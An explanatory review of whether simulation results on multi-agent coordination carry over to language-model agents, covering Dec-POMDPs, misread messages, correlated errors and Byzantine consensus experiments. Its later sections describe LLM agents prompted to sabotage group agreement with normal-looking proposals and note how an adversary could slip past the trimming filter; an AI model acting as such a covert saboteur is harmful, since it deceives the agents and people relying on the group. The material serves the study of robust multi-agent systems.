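# Do simulation results on multi-agent coordination hold for agents built on language models?

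## Simulated agents, language-model agents and what transfer means

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several separate decision-makers to act in ways that fit together. For example, two robots have to settle who goes first through a narrow passage, a set of computers has to agree on one value for a shared record, or a group of programs has to split up a job without duplicating work. For decades researchers studied such problems with agents simple enough to write down as rules or to train from scratch. In the last few years, agents built on large language models (LLMs) have taken on the same sort of work. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some researchers now test directly whether the older results hold for these newer agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) does so for the classical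 theory of how groups reach agreement.

*Simulated agent* refers to the older kind of agent, which follows a written rule, a mathematical update, or a policy (a mapping from what the agent has seen to what it does) learned from rewards.

### Where the simulation results come from

Most of the older results come from agent-based modelling, multi-agent reinforcement learning and the theory of distributed algorithms.

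In an agent-based model, researchers put many agents with simple rules into one environment and record what the group does. They usually claim that a given set of individual rules is enough to produce a given collective pattern. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, call this a sufficiency test. Such a test leaves open whether very different rules would produce the same pattern. One of their models is Sugarscape, whose agents roam a grid, eat a resource called sugar, trade, fight and pass cultural traits to their neighbours.

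Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error on the rewards they collect in a shared environment. A typical paper claims that one training method earns more reward than competing methods on a named set of tasks. Claims about the best possible team behaviour are rarer, because there are far too many possibilities to search. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) counts the possible joint plans for four agents, each with four actions, five possible observations and a memory of ten observations. The total has more than 23 million digits.

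The theory of distributed algorithms is about how computers can cooperate over a network when some of them may fail. Its typical result is a proof that an algorithm with some guaranteed property can or cannot exist under stated conditions. A central case involves Byzantine agents, group members that may send any message, including ones meant to prevent agreement. Anand and Pappas state the theorem that, in a fully connected network where all agents act in step and messages arrive reliably, N agents of which B are Byzantine can reach exact agreement if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. A group of four can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

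Some of these claims may hold for LLM agents while others fail. An existence theorem stays true whatever an LLM does, since it concerns the best available algorithm and implies nothing about a group that follows some other procedure. Where their LLM agents failed to agree, Anand and Pappas describe a gap between the prompted behaviour and a good update rule, and they do not claim to have contradicted the theory. An agent-based result is about a rule, so it applies to LLM agents only as far as they act roughly as if they followed that rule. A MARL ranking of training methods has no direct counterpart for an agent that nobody trains on the task. The knowledge that could carry over from MARL is mostly about the tasks, such as which ones are too hard for agents that have never met.

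### What an LLM agent is

An *LLM agent* is a system in which a large language model chooses actions from a text description of its situation. In the usual construction, as Amato describes it, a hand-written function turns the state of the environment into text, and a prompt adds the rules and the currently legal moves. The model picks a move, and more code converts it into a form the environment accepts. The agent's behaviour comes from pretraining, the prompt, and whatever memory and tools the designers attach, rather than from task rewards or a written rule of conduct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with older software agents, whose designers programmed beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and could therefore inspect them.

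Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, distinguish two kinds of language-model agent. A *text agent* receives a new prompt for every action. A *code agent* reads the description of the game once and writes a program that plays all of it. Apart from having an LLM as its author, the running program is hard to distinguish from a simulated agent. Hayler and colleagues treat writing one such program as the counterpart of one complete training run in reinforcement learning, which gives the two literatures a common unit of comparison. They concede that the analogy is looser for text agents, which never produce an explicit plan.

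Some researchers do train LLMs on a reward that all the agents share. Amato covers methods that do this by treating each whole reply as one action. Such systems fall between the two categories, and results about them don't show what a model that is only prompted will do. Unless otherwise stated, "LLM agent" means one without further training on the task.

### Describing the task without describing the agent

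Comparing the two kinds of agent requires a description of the task that does not depend on which kind is playing. The standard description for teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Cat & Dog, a small game from Hayler and colleagues, has all the parts of a Dec-POMDP. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which.

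- *States* are the possible situations. Here a state records which animal it is, whether a light is on, and whether the wall still stands.
- *Actions* are what each agent can do. Alice can signal with the light for free, pay 5 to remove the wall, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. Bob can guess, or bail out for 0.5.
- *Observations* are what each agent sees of the state. Alice sees the animal. Bob sees only the light, unless the wall is gone. This is partial observability, and in longer tasks it means that an agent has to remember what it saw earlier.
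- *Transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. In this game they are simple: if Alice removes the wall, the wall is gone.
- The *shared reward* is one score for the whole team. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong guess costs 10.

A full specification also sets the number of steps and, in some tasks, a discount on later rewards. It doesn't include neural networks or language, so researchers can give the same Dec-POMDP to a trained policy as numbers and to an LLM as text. The text version is not quite equivalent, because words like "light" and "wall" carry meanings that numbers lack.

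*Self-play* scores an agent with a copy of itself as partner. *Cross-play* scores it with an independently made partner, averaged over both ways of handing out the roles:

J(i, j) = ½ × [score with i as Alice and j as Bob + score with j as Alice and i as Bob]

Self-play and cross-play scores can differ widely. In Cat & Dog, "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, but each works only if both players use it. Two copies that share either convention score 10 every time. If pairs are drawn at random from a large pool in which half the agents use each convention, half the pairs score 10 and half score −10, for an average of 0. If Alice removes the wall instead, and her partner guesses what he sees, the team always scores 5. *Zero-shot coordination* means doing well in cross-play without prior contact or further training, and it is the relevant skill wherever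 agents from different developers interact.

Hayler and colleagues use "self-play" to mean two instances of the same LLM playing different roles with the same prompt. They point out that even these instances are not guaranteed to settle on compatible behaviour.

### Methods, findings and quantities

Whether a simulation result transfers depends on which part of it one means. A *method* is an algorithm or protocol, and it transfers if it still works with LLM agents. A *finding* is the direction of an effect, such as agents coordinating better when they can exchange messages. A *quantity* is a threshold or rate, such as the limit of just under one third on the share of Byzantine agents.

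Anand and Pappas put LLM agents behind a filter that, in each round, discards the B highest and B lowest proposals before an agent computes its next one. Agreement rose in fully connected groups. This counts as transfer of a method, although ordinary code does the trimming. The experiment is evidence that LLM agents can work behind the filter, but not that they would carry out the same procedure if a prompt merely described it.

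A general finding can hold for LLM agents even when its numerical prediction does not. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave programming jobs to teams of one to five LLM agents and compared the speedup with Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speedup based on the share of a job that can run in parallel. Jobs with more parallel work gained more from extra agents, as the law implies, but the speedup on highly parallel jobs stayed significantly below the formula's value. This doesn't contradict the law, which gives only an upper limit, but anyone who had used that limit as a forecast when choosing a team size would have used too many agents.

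Lower scores probably cause the most confusion about whether a result transfers. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that adding messages raises the success rate of simulated teams from 0.60 to 0.90, and that of LLM teams on the same task from 0.20 to 0.50. The LLM teams do worse both with and without messages, but the effect of messages transfers, because they add 0.30 for both kinds of team. Someone who compared only 0.90 with 0.50 would wrongly conclude that the effect had not transferred.

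How well the effect survives does depend on how one measures it. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a statistics paper on carrying trial results over to new populations, treats generalization as estimating an effect in the new group without running the trial there. The inputs are the original trial and background information on the new group, sometimes including how that group fares without the treatment. Applied to the invented example, this means predicting the LLM teams' score with messages from the simulated results and the LLM baseline of 0.20:

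| Measure of the effect | Simulated teams | LLM teams | LLM score one would predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in success rate | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Share of failures removed | 75% | 37.5% | 0.80 |

Only the prediction of 0.50 is correct, because the example was built around differences. Real data may not follow that pattern. Messages help both kinds of team on all four measures, so a claim about the direction of their effect is much safer than a claim about its size.

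### What a matched test holds fixed

A *matched test* keeps the task, payoffs and information the same and changes only the kind of agent. This means using the same states and transitions, rewards, available actions and messages, number of agents, connections between agents, number of rounds, and rule for scoring success. The agents' memory must also match. Most of the agreement literature assumes agents without memory, so Anand and Pappas gave each LLM agent only the proposals from the previous round.

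Details that seem too small to matter can change a simulation's result. Axtell and colleagues tried to reproduce, inside Sugarscape, a much simpler model by Axelrod in which villages on a grid copy cultural traits from neighbours who already resemble them. They stopped the Sugarscape agents from moving, filled every cell of the grid, limited vision to the four nearest neighbours and installed Axelrod's copying rule. They left in a difference in the order of action because it seemed harmless. In Sugarscape, each agent acted once per pass, in shuffled order, while Axelrod's program drew from all the agents at random each time, so some acted twice and others not at all. Eleven of twelve comparisons were statistically indistinguishable. In the twelfth, on a 20 × 20 grid, Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. When they matched the order of action,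 the gap disappeared.

Even the mismatched version reproduced the pattern that interested Axelrod most, in which the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows. Axtell and colleagues call this relational equivalence and distinguish it from the stricter standard of matching distributions. Roughly, a model that meets only the weaker standard reproduces the finding but not the quantities.

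Recent LLM studies differ a good deal in how closely they match:

- The narrowest swap is in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), which uses Schelling's model of segregation, where agents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. A single agent hands the job of judging who is similar to an LLM, and the original rule still decides whether that agent is content.
- In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), rule-based agents with explicit preferences for production and attack play in the same environment, over the same range of settings, as the LLM agents.
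- Amato describes a looser case, a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues in which the LLM agents received the rules in plain language and hand-built supporting code that the reinforcement-learning agents did without. A similar score in such a comparison doesn't isolate the kind of agent.

Prompts make perfect matching difficult because a prompt can give agents part of the answer. Anand and Pappas told their honest agents to move toward the bulk of the other proposals, which is already a rough agreement rule. Their experiment therefore tested one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, together with that instruction. Changing the model or the wording would in effect create a different agent.

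Axtell and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical test makes it easier to conclude that two models agree when there are few runs, because almost no difference is then significant. Samples tend to be small in LLM experiments because calls cost money. Anand and Pappas ran 30 trials per setting in their main experiment on fully connected groups and 10 in the side experiments. If seven of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 40% to 89%, so finding no difference with so few runs is weak evidence for transfer.

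### Imitating people, and moving from simulation to reality

Many agent-based models were built to study people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers usually used them to test hypotheses about human behaviour where experiments on people were difficult or costly. LLMs have revived this work, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists more flexible behaviour and lower costs than studies with human subjects among their attractions. These simulations succeed when their agents resemble the people they represent. An LLM that substitutes for an individual has to reflect that person's preferences, beliefs and ways of thinking, not just resemble people on average, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). Simulation results transfer to LLM agents if those agents behave as the simulation predicts, which is a different standard.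 A group of LLM agents could meet it while behaving quite unlike people, or the reverse.

Robotics has its own transfer problem, the gap between simulation and reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score on the same metric in the real environment. A matched test instead keeps the environment fixed and changes the agent.

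LLM agents can face both problems in turn, because most tests of them also take place in simulated environments. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) ran 25 independent simulations per configuration, and *The Energy Society* (2026) built an artificial world to study cooperation under pressure to survive. Such tests differ from evidence gathered from agents on long-running real tasks. A result that carries over from simulated agents to LLM agents in a simulated environment may still fail in use, even for a reason as ordinary as the user's language. Liu and colleagues cite a study of tool use in which GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones. Typically the models understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in a language the tool did not accept.

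## How observation, communication and hidden information differ

Replacing simulated agents with LLM agents changes several things at once, including what the agents see and remember, what their messages mean, when they act and how alike they are. Some multi-agent researchers think the result hardly counts as a multi-agent system. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many groups of LLMs lack features that multi-agent theory presupposes. They make four complaints:

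- *Social ability.* Developers train LLMs to answer users rather than to cooperate or compete with other agents. Prompts or a controlling program then script the cooperation.
- *Environments.* Multi-agent theory describes an environment without assuming who will act in it. Designers of LLM systems build it around the model, and the vast majority of about 110 benchmark papers from 2023 to 2025 represented it as text.
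- *Coordination and communication.* Agents usually work in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches, and they talk in natural language. The authors found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting at their own pace. For scale, they point to a reading list of more than 1,400 papers on LLM agents.
- *Emergence.* Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it.

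A lack of social training threatens simulation results about bargaining, or about teams whose members must work out what the others know. It doesn't threaten results like Schelling's, because the agents in his segregation model can't negotiate or infer beliefs either. La Malfa and colleagues also object that LLMs behave partly at random, which is a problem in environments meant to be deterministic. This objection seems weaker, because the standard theory treats randomness in an agent's choices as part of its policy, and Amato defines policies that allow for it. Randomness does mean, however, that a designer can't guarantee an agent will always carry out a safety procedure.

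La Malfa and colleagues themselves list some replies, such as that a central controlling program is enough for complex tasks and that better memory will fix many current faults. Other researchers disagree about the remedy. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, would start from a traditional agent with explicit goals, let an LLM handle the practicalities, and have the agent check the results. Bădică and colleagues share the worry about reinventing old work but say natural language offers flexibility that formal agent languages lacked. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, want new theory because LLM agents already know a great deal about language and social life when they first meet, while MARL agents start with almost no such knowledge. All of these positions are too general to show which results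 transfer. Taking the differences one at a time and asking which results rely on the assumption that changes is more useful.

### What an agent sees

In a typical simulation, an observation is a vector of numbers from a fixed set. An agent that learns from scratch learns what those numbers mean only through rewards. If a researcher switched the code for "light on" with the code for "light off" everywhere, a large pool of such agents would still learn much the same mix of behaviour. An LLM agent receives words, and it already has associations with them from pretraining.

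The formal description can accommodate this change. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds three items to the Dec-POMDP: a vocabulary of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the length of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once) and a maximum response length. Since the vocabulary and the window are finite, so is the set of possible prompts. Theorems about finite Dec-POMDPs therefore still apply, including the theorem that some best joint policy involves no randomness. But methods that enumerate the observations are infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

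Results that treat equivalent options as interchangeable are most at risk of failing for LLM agents. In Cat & Dog, removing the wall, for a sure 5, was the better plan because agents split evenly between the two light conventions. If the wording led 90% of LLM agents (an invented figure) to "light on means cat", two random agents would share a convention with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the average score would be 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 10 = 6.4. Using the light beats removing the wall whenever more than about 85% of the pool leans the same way. The simulation's recommendation would then be wrong for these agents, even though the states, actions and rewards are unchanged. Experiments on games are needed to measure how strongly wording biases real models towards one convention.

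### What an agent remembers

In theory, a policy takes an agent's complete history of actions and observations as input. A simulated agent may instead keep an exact belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and update it after each observation. An LLM agent has the text in its context window and anything its designers let it store and retrieve.

An agent's context window can fill quickly in a group. If 50 agents each send every other agent a 200-token message per round, each agent receives 9,800 tokens a round, and a window of one million tokens is full after about 102 rounds. A rule-based agent that only tracks the group's average needs to store one number. Once the window is full, the designer has to drop old text or summarise it, and the summary may leave out something the agent needs later. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily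 worse than policies that use the history. This difference therefore casts doubt mainly on results for long tasks where early information matters later. It does not undermine results from simulations whose agents had no memory, as in most of the agreement literature.

A language model can misuse text that is in its context window. La Malfa and colleagues recount that the developers of CAMEL, a 2023 system in which two LLMs work through a task by instructing each other, saw agents swap roles, repeat instructions and get stuck in endless exchanges. Newer models probably do this less. Agents in simulations follow written rules, so they can't fail in this way.

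When MARL agents train together, each agent's learning changes the problem the others face, and much of the theory concerns whether the group's behaviour ever stabilises. Prompted LLM agents keep their weights fixed, so Ferrarotti and colleagues consider this source of instability less central for them. Their behaviour still changes as the conversation grows, but that change may be lost with the context. After a restart, MARL agents still have the conventions they learned, because these are stored in their weights, but LLM agents may have to re-establish any they reached in conversation unless someone saves the text.

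### What a message means

Simulations often treat a message as a symbol from a short list that arrives intact. MARL methods with central control go further and assume what Amato calls "fast, free, and perfect communication". But a message that arrives intact can still be misunderstood. If Alice uses a light to signal an animal to Bob, he may see the light without error and still guess the wrong animal. Two LLM agents that have never interacted can both use English, but an English sentence may have more than one meaning.

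Traditional agent languages have different message types for asking an agent to look something up and asking it to find out from someone else, but ordinary English often leaves the difference to context. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a user who wants to avoid a visitor and has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The user wants the host's agent to look up the time, but it might instead ask the visitor and mention who wants to know. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues more generally that small losses occur when the sender compresses its internal state into words and the receiver reconstructs a state from them, and that these losses can add up over repeated exchanges until the agents no longer mean the same thing.

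Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, measured how often models misread a message. They gave five open-weight models 6,629 benchmark questions and used a separate multiple-choice test to check whether each model could identify the task each question set. A typical wrong option asked for a category when the question asked for a particular person or thing. Misreading ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Nemotron's rate probably overstates how often it misunderstood, because most of its extra errors involved the last option on the list. When the intended task was listed first or second, the worst model still misread 3.8 times as often as the best. The study tested single questions rather than conversations between agents, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often agents working together misread messages.

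A small game shows how such rates affect coordination. Two agents each see one random bit, and both must say whether the bits match.

- *Without messages*, an agent's own bit tells it nothing about whether the two match. Each agent is right half the time at best, so the team can't beat 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only if both agents always give the same fixed answer. If they guess separately, both are right a quarter of the time.
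- *With perfect messages*, both always know the answer, and the team scores 1.
- *With 90% reading accuracy* and independent errors, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The finding that messages help still holds, but the team's result drops from 1 to 0.81. If reading accuracy fell below about 71% (the square root of one half), the team would do better to ignore its messages and give the fixed answer.

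Repeating a message is the usual engineering remedy for noise, but it may not work for LLMs. If each reading failed independently, sending the message three times and taking the majority would raise reading accuracy from 0.9 to 0.972, and the team's success to about 0.94. But Yang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely output, and five repeats reproduced the misreading rate on every dataset to within 0.07 percentage points. Such a receiver will tend to misread the same sentence in the same way each time. Rewording the message is more promising. Most of the improvement that Yang and colleagues achieved came from adding a line that stated what kind of answer the sender wanted.

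Larger groups suffer more if everyone has to understand. Suppose one agent broadcasts an instruction and the task fails unless every receiver reads it correctly. With independent errors, the chance of success is the individual reading accuracy raised to the power of the number of receivers:

| Reading accuracy | All of 10 agents | All of 50 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 98.3% (Qwen3.6's rate) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
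| 89.3% (Nemotron's rate) | 0.32 | 0.003 |

A simulation with error-free symbols gives a probability of 1 that every member understands a message, whatever the group size, so it does not show how this probability falls as the group grows. Tasks that need only a majority to understand are much less likely to fail. If each member reads a message with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, 25 members of a group of 50 will almost never misread the same message.

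### Copies of one model

The calculations above assume that agents err independently, but fifty copies of one model with the same prompt tend to misread the same messages. If they always erred together, the broadcast at 99% accuracy per agent would succeed 99% of the time instead of 61%. If no two agents erred on the same message, it would succeed only 50% of the time. Shared errors therefore help when every agent has to do the same thing, but hurt when a group relies on individual errors cancelling out, as in a vote or an average.

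How much they hurt depends on the correlation between the agents' errors, ρ. A standard formula converts N correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation (ρ) of 0.679 between agents built on the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number of forecasters (N_eff) can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the market's 5.2-point margin of error, so the market may not have been worse, but it clearly gained little from the extra copies. By contrast, a majority vote of eleven independent forecasters, each right 70% of the time, would be right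 92% of the time.

Mixing models helps only somewhat. The same study found a ρ of 0.396 between different models, so ten agents count as about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different LLMs correlate more with each other than with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company. Errors can also build up over time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies financial markets in which LLM agents keep updating a shared state, so each new decision starts from the effects of earlier errors. Its analysis shows that the shared part of the error does not average out as the number of agents grows.

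Simulated agents, like those built on language models, aren't always independent. Agents in an agent-based model often follow the same rule, and MARL researchers sometimes train a single network for the whole team. Dec-POMDP theory allows identical policies, but results that also assume agents make errors independently may not hold when agents share a policy. These include most arguments that a large group is wiser than its members.

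### When agents act

In a Dec-POMDP, all agents act simultaneously at each step. LLM agents working on real tasks finish at different times, because one may write ten words while another writes a thousand or waits for a slow tool.

Suppose two agents each have to take one of two jobs. If they choose at random and simultaneously, they pick the same job half the time. If they take turns and the second can see what the first took, they can always avoid this. If each works at its own pace, the outcome depends on whether the second agent looks before or after the first one's claim appears. The order of action can matter a great deal even in a rule-based model, as the mismatch between Sugarscape and Axelrod's model showed.

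If La Malfa and colleagues are right that most LLM systems run in sequence or in parallel batches, then many LLM experiments can closely copy a simulation's timing. This makes matched tests easier, but those tests don't show what happens when agents work at their own pace. Results that count rounds or need agents to act in step may not hold in that case, including the 3B + 1 condition for exact agreement as stated earlier.

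The models may be less of an obstacle than the software around them. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) finds that current models can handle concurrent subtasks and react to new events without special training, though they don't always match models trained for a particular domain. Its tests include streaming video, system monitoring and video games. To coordinate without a common clock, agents must react to events in time, but they must also avoid deadlock, in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed.

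### Sorting the gap by observation, action, transition and reward

Liu and colleagues propose a way to classify failures when agents move from a test environment to real use. They attribute the drop in performance to four parts of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent making decisions over time. They apply the scheme to agents built on foundation models, a class of large pretrained models that includes LLMs.

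| Part | The gap in robotics | The gap for an LLM agent | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Real sensors are noisier or calibrated differently | Users make typos or write in another language | Reword the request so that the right action stays the same |
| Action | Motors respond late or imprecisely | Many available tools overlap | Add decoy tools with the same name |
| Transition | Objects move differently than in the simulator | Tools time out or return half an answer | Make the first tool call fail |
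| Reward | The score leaves out part of the real goal | The score counts accuracy but not delay or cost | Add redundant tools with hidden fees |

The proposal is mostly a research agenda, and its only detailed data concern observation. The tool-use study covered instructions in Hindi and Igbo as well as English and Chinese. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors in 10% of cases in English, 49.5% in Chinese and 18% in Igbo. All five models did worse in Chinese than in Igbo, although there is far less Igbo text to train on. Poor comprehension is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and the results fit the explanation that models copy the user's language into the tool's settings.

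The four-part scheme leaves out the other agents, even though they can affect the score. In Cat & Dog, the score is 10 when Bob shares Alice's convention and −10 when he uses the opposite one. Alice sees the same animal and has the same actions, rules and rewards in both cases, so none of the four parts explains the difference.

One could treat Bob as part of Alice's environment and call the drop a transition gap, since the outcome of her signal depends on what he does with it. For Alice, the probability of the next state s′ after her action a is then

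P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | h_B) × T(s, a, b, s′)

where the sum runs over Bob's possible actions b, π_B is his policy, h_B is what he has seen so far and T is the game's own transition rule. Replacing Bob changes π_B and leaves T alone. The trouble with merging them is that they need different remedies. A wrong T calls for a better simulator, while a mismatched π_B calls for an agreed convention. Misread messages are just as hard to place, because the same misunderstanding could be a fault in the sender's action or in the receiver's observation. Correlated errors have no place at all, since they are a property of the group. Each of ten copies could pass all four kinds of test alone, and together they would still be worth fewer than two independent forecasters.

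The omission also affects the remedies. Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, varying the training environment so that the agent learns to handle the differences it will meet in use. For a group, training would also have to vary the agent's partners. Otherwise, Alice could train on typos and tool failures without ever meeting a Bob who interprets her light in the opposite way.

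## Tests against theorems and algorithms from distributed computing

Distributed computing is a natural place to test transfer because its central theorems give the exact number of unreliable members a group can have and still function. Many tests with LLM agents use the *consensus problem*. Each agent starts with a value, the agents exchange messages in rounds, and all honest agents must end with the same value. Many versions add a validity condition, such as requiring the final value to be one that an honest agent started with. Without such a condition, agents could solve the problem by ignoring each other and always answering 0.

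### What the threshold guarantees

The condition N ≥ 3B + 1, which Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980, is stricter than a simple majority because a Byzantine agent can tell different members different things. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have to agree and one of them may be Byzantine. Ben tells Ann "1", and Cleo tells Ann that Ben told her "0". Either Ben gave them different values or Cleo is lying about what he said, and Ann can't tell which. With a fourth agent, Ann has another report to compare, and one Byzantine agent can no longer prevent the honest members from agreeing. The agents still need at least B + 1 rounds of messages. If some of them can't talk directly, the network must also stay connected when any 2B agents are removed.

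The condition guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, so it helps a group only if every honest member follows such a procedure exactly. An LLM agent that misapplies the procedure counts as faulty under the theorem, even if its prompt calls it honest. A group of 16 can tolerate at most five faulty members, so two saboteurs would leave room for only three agents that misapply the procedure, and copies of one model may well make the same mistake together.

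### Llama agents with and without a filter

Anand and Pappas always used 15 honest agents and varied the number of Byzantine ones, B, so the total was N = 15 + B. The condition then becomes 15 + B ≥ 3B + 1, which simplifies to B ≤ 7. With eight Byzantine agents, the group has 23 members but would need 25 to meet the condition.

The agents, all copies of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50. The honest ones started from random values. In each round an agent saw only its own current value and everyone's latest proposals. A run succeeded if all 15 honest agents held the same integer after the last round. The Byzantine agents had instructions to split the group, with some pushing for low values and others for high ones, while making proposals that looked normal.

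In the main experiment, with 30 runs per setting, the success rate fell steadily as B rose, and groups failed well before B reached 7. With the trimming filter, which hides the B highest and B lowest proposals from each honest agent, the success rate was about 100%. A side experiment varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, with 10 runs per setting:

| Temperature | B = 0, no filter | B = 2, no filter | B = 2, filter | B = 4, no filter | B = 4, filter |
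| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Extra time did not rescue the unfiltered groups. With six Byzantine agents, all 30 runs failed, whether they lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

To see how the filter works in a smaller group, suppose five honest agents have the values 12, 18, 25, 31 and 40, and two Byzantine agents propose 1 and 49.

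- The filter sorts the proposals: 1, 12, 18, 25, 31, 40, 49.
- It drops the two lowest (1 and 12) and the two highest (40 and 49).
- Each honest agent sees 18, 25 and 31, and chooses its next proposal.

The filter has removed two honest values along with the two false ones, but every value that survives must lie within the honest range. A false value below 12 could survive only if the filter dropped two even lower ones first, which would take three Byzantine agents. If the honest agents all choose values between 18 and 31, the gap between their highest and lowest values shrinks from 28 to at most 13 in one round. The classical algorithm makes this choice with a fixed formula, while Anand and Pappas left it to the language model.

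The experiment is a weaker test of the 3B + 1 threshold than it seems. The threshold is necessary when Byzantine agents can tell different members different things, but here each one broadcast one number to everybody, so all the honest agents had the same list of numbers. Any fixed rule, such as "take the median", would have brought them to the same value in one round, however many Byzantine agents there were. The unfiltered groups therefore failed mainly because their honest members did not apply a common rule.

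Two other results support this explanation. Without any Byzantine agents, unfiltered groups still failed in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the setting. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to drop six values from each end in a group with no Byzantine agents, success rose from 60% to 100%. The filter had no false values to remove, but it left only the middle three of 15 values, which gave the agents less room to disagree.

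The filter also kept working beyond B = 7, where the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. Anand and Pappas explain that the theorem implies only that some adversary could defeat the group, and that their adversary pushed toward extreme values, which the filter removes. A cleverer adversary would propose values within the honest agents' range. If the two Byzantine agents in the example proposed 20 and 30, the filter would leave 20, 25 and 30, two of which are false. The Byzantine agents also had no information about the filter.

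Results were less favourable to the filter on a network where not every agent could talk to every other. The classical condition for trimming on such a network is roughly that, after any B agents are set aside as possible saboteurs, any two separate groups drawn from the rest must include at least one agent that hears from at least B + 1 of the remaining agents outside its own group. Otherwise both groups could discard everything from outside as extreme and settle on different values. Anand and Pappas checked every possible division of their network and found that the condition held up to B = 4. Agreement was common up to that point and rarer beyond it, but the filter added little.

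Anand and Pappas suggest that the dense network already made the group robust. This seems inconsistent with their main result, since unfiltered groups did badly on a fully connected network, which is even denser. Agents with fewer neighbours may do better because they have fewer numbers to reconcile, but the experiment doesn't test that. The decline after B = 4 is also weak evidence that a threshold carries over to LLM agents, because more saboteurs would make agreement harder under almost any theory.

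The filter's benefit in fully connected groups is too large to be luck. Across the three temperatures, unfiltered groups with two Byzantine agents succeeded in 9 of 30 runs and filtered groups in all 30. The exact rates are much less certain, since ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and 30 in 30 with one as low as 89%. The model is also tiny by current standards, so the unfiltered groups' failures are weak evidence of how stronger models would do.

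### Groups that stall

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer used larger models, Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and a stricter game. Agents again proposed numbers from 0 to 50, each with a written justification, and after each round all agents voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid consensus only if the honest agents had agreed on a number that one of them had started with.

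Without any Byzantine agents, 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid consensus. The larger model did so in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Unlike coded algorithms, the agents were also affected by the mention of a threat. When the prompt for the 14-billion-parameter model left out any mention of possible Byzantine agents, valid consensus rose from 59.1% to 75.4% and the groups needed about half as many rounds.

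Most failures were timeouts, which distributed computing classes as failures of *liveness* rather than *safety*. Liveness means that the group eventually settles on something, and safety means that it never settles on a wrong result. The pattern held when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became much rarer, but the Byzantine agents hardly ever steered the group to a bad value. With eight honest agents, the classical condition holds for up to three Byzantine agents, so a suitable algorithm would have succeeded in three of these four settings.

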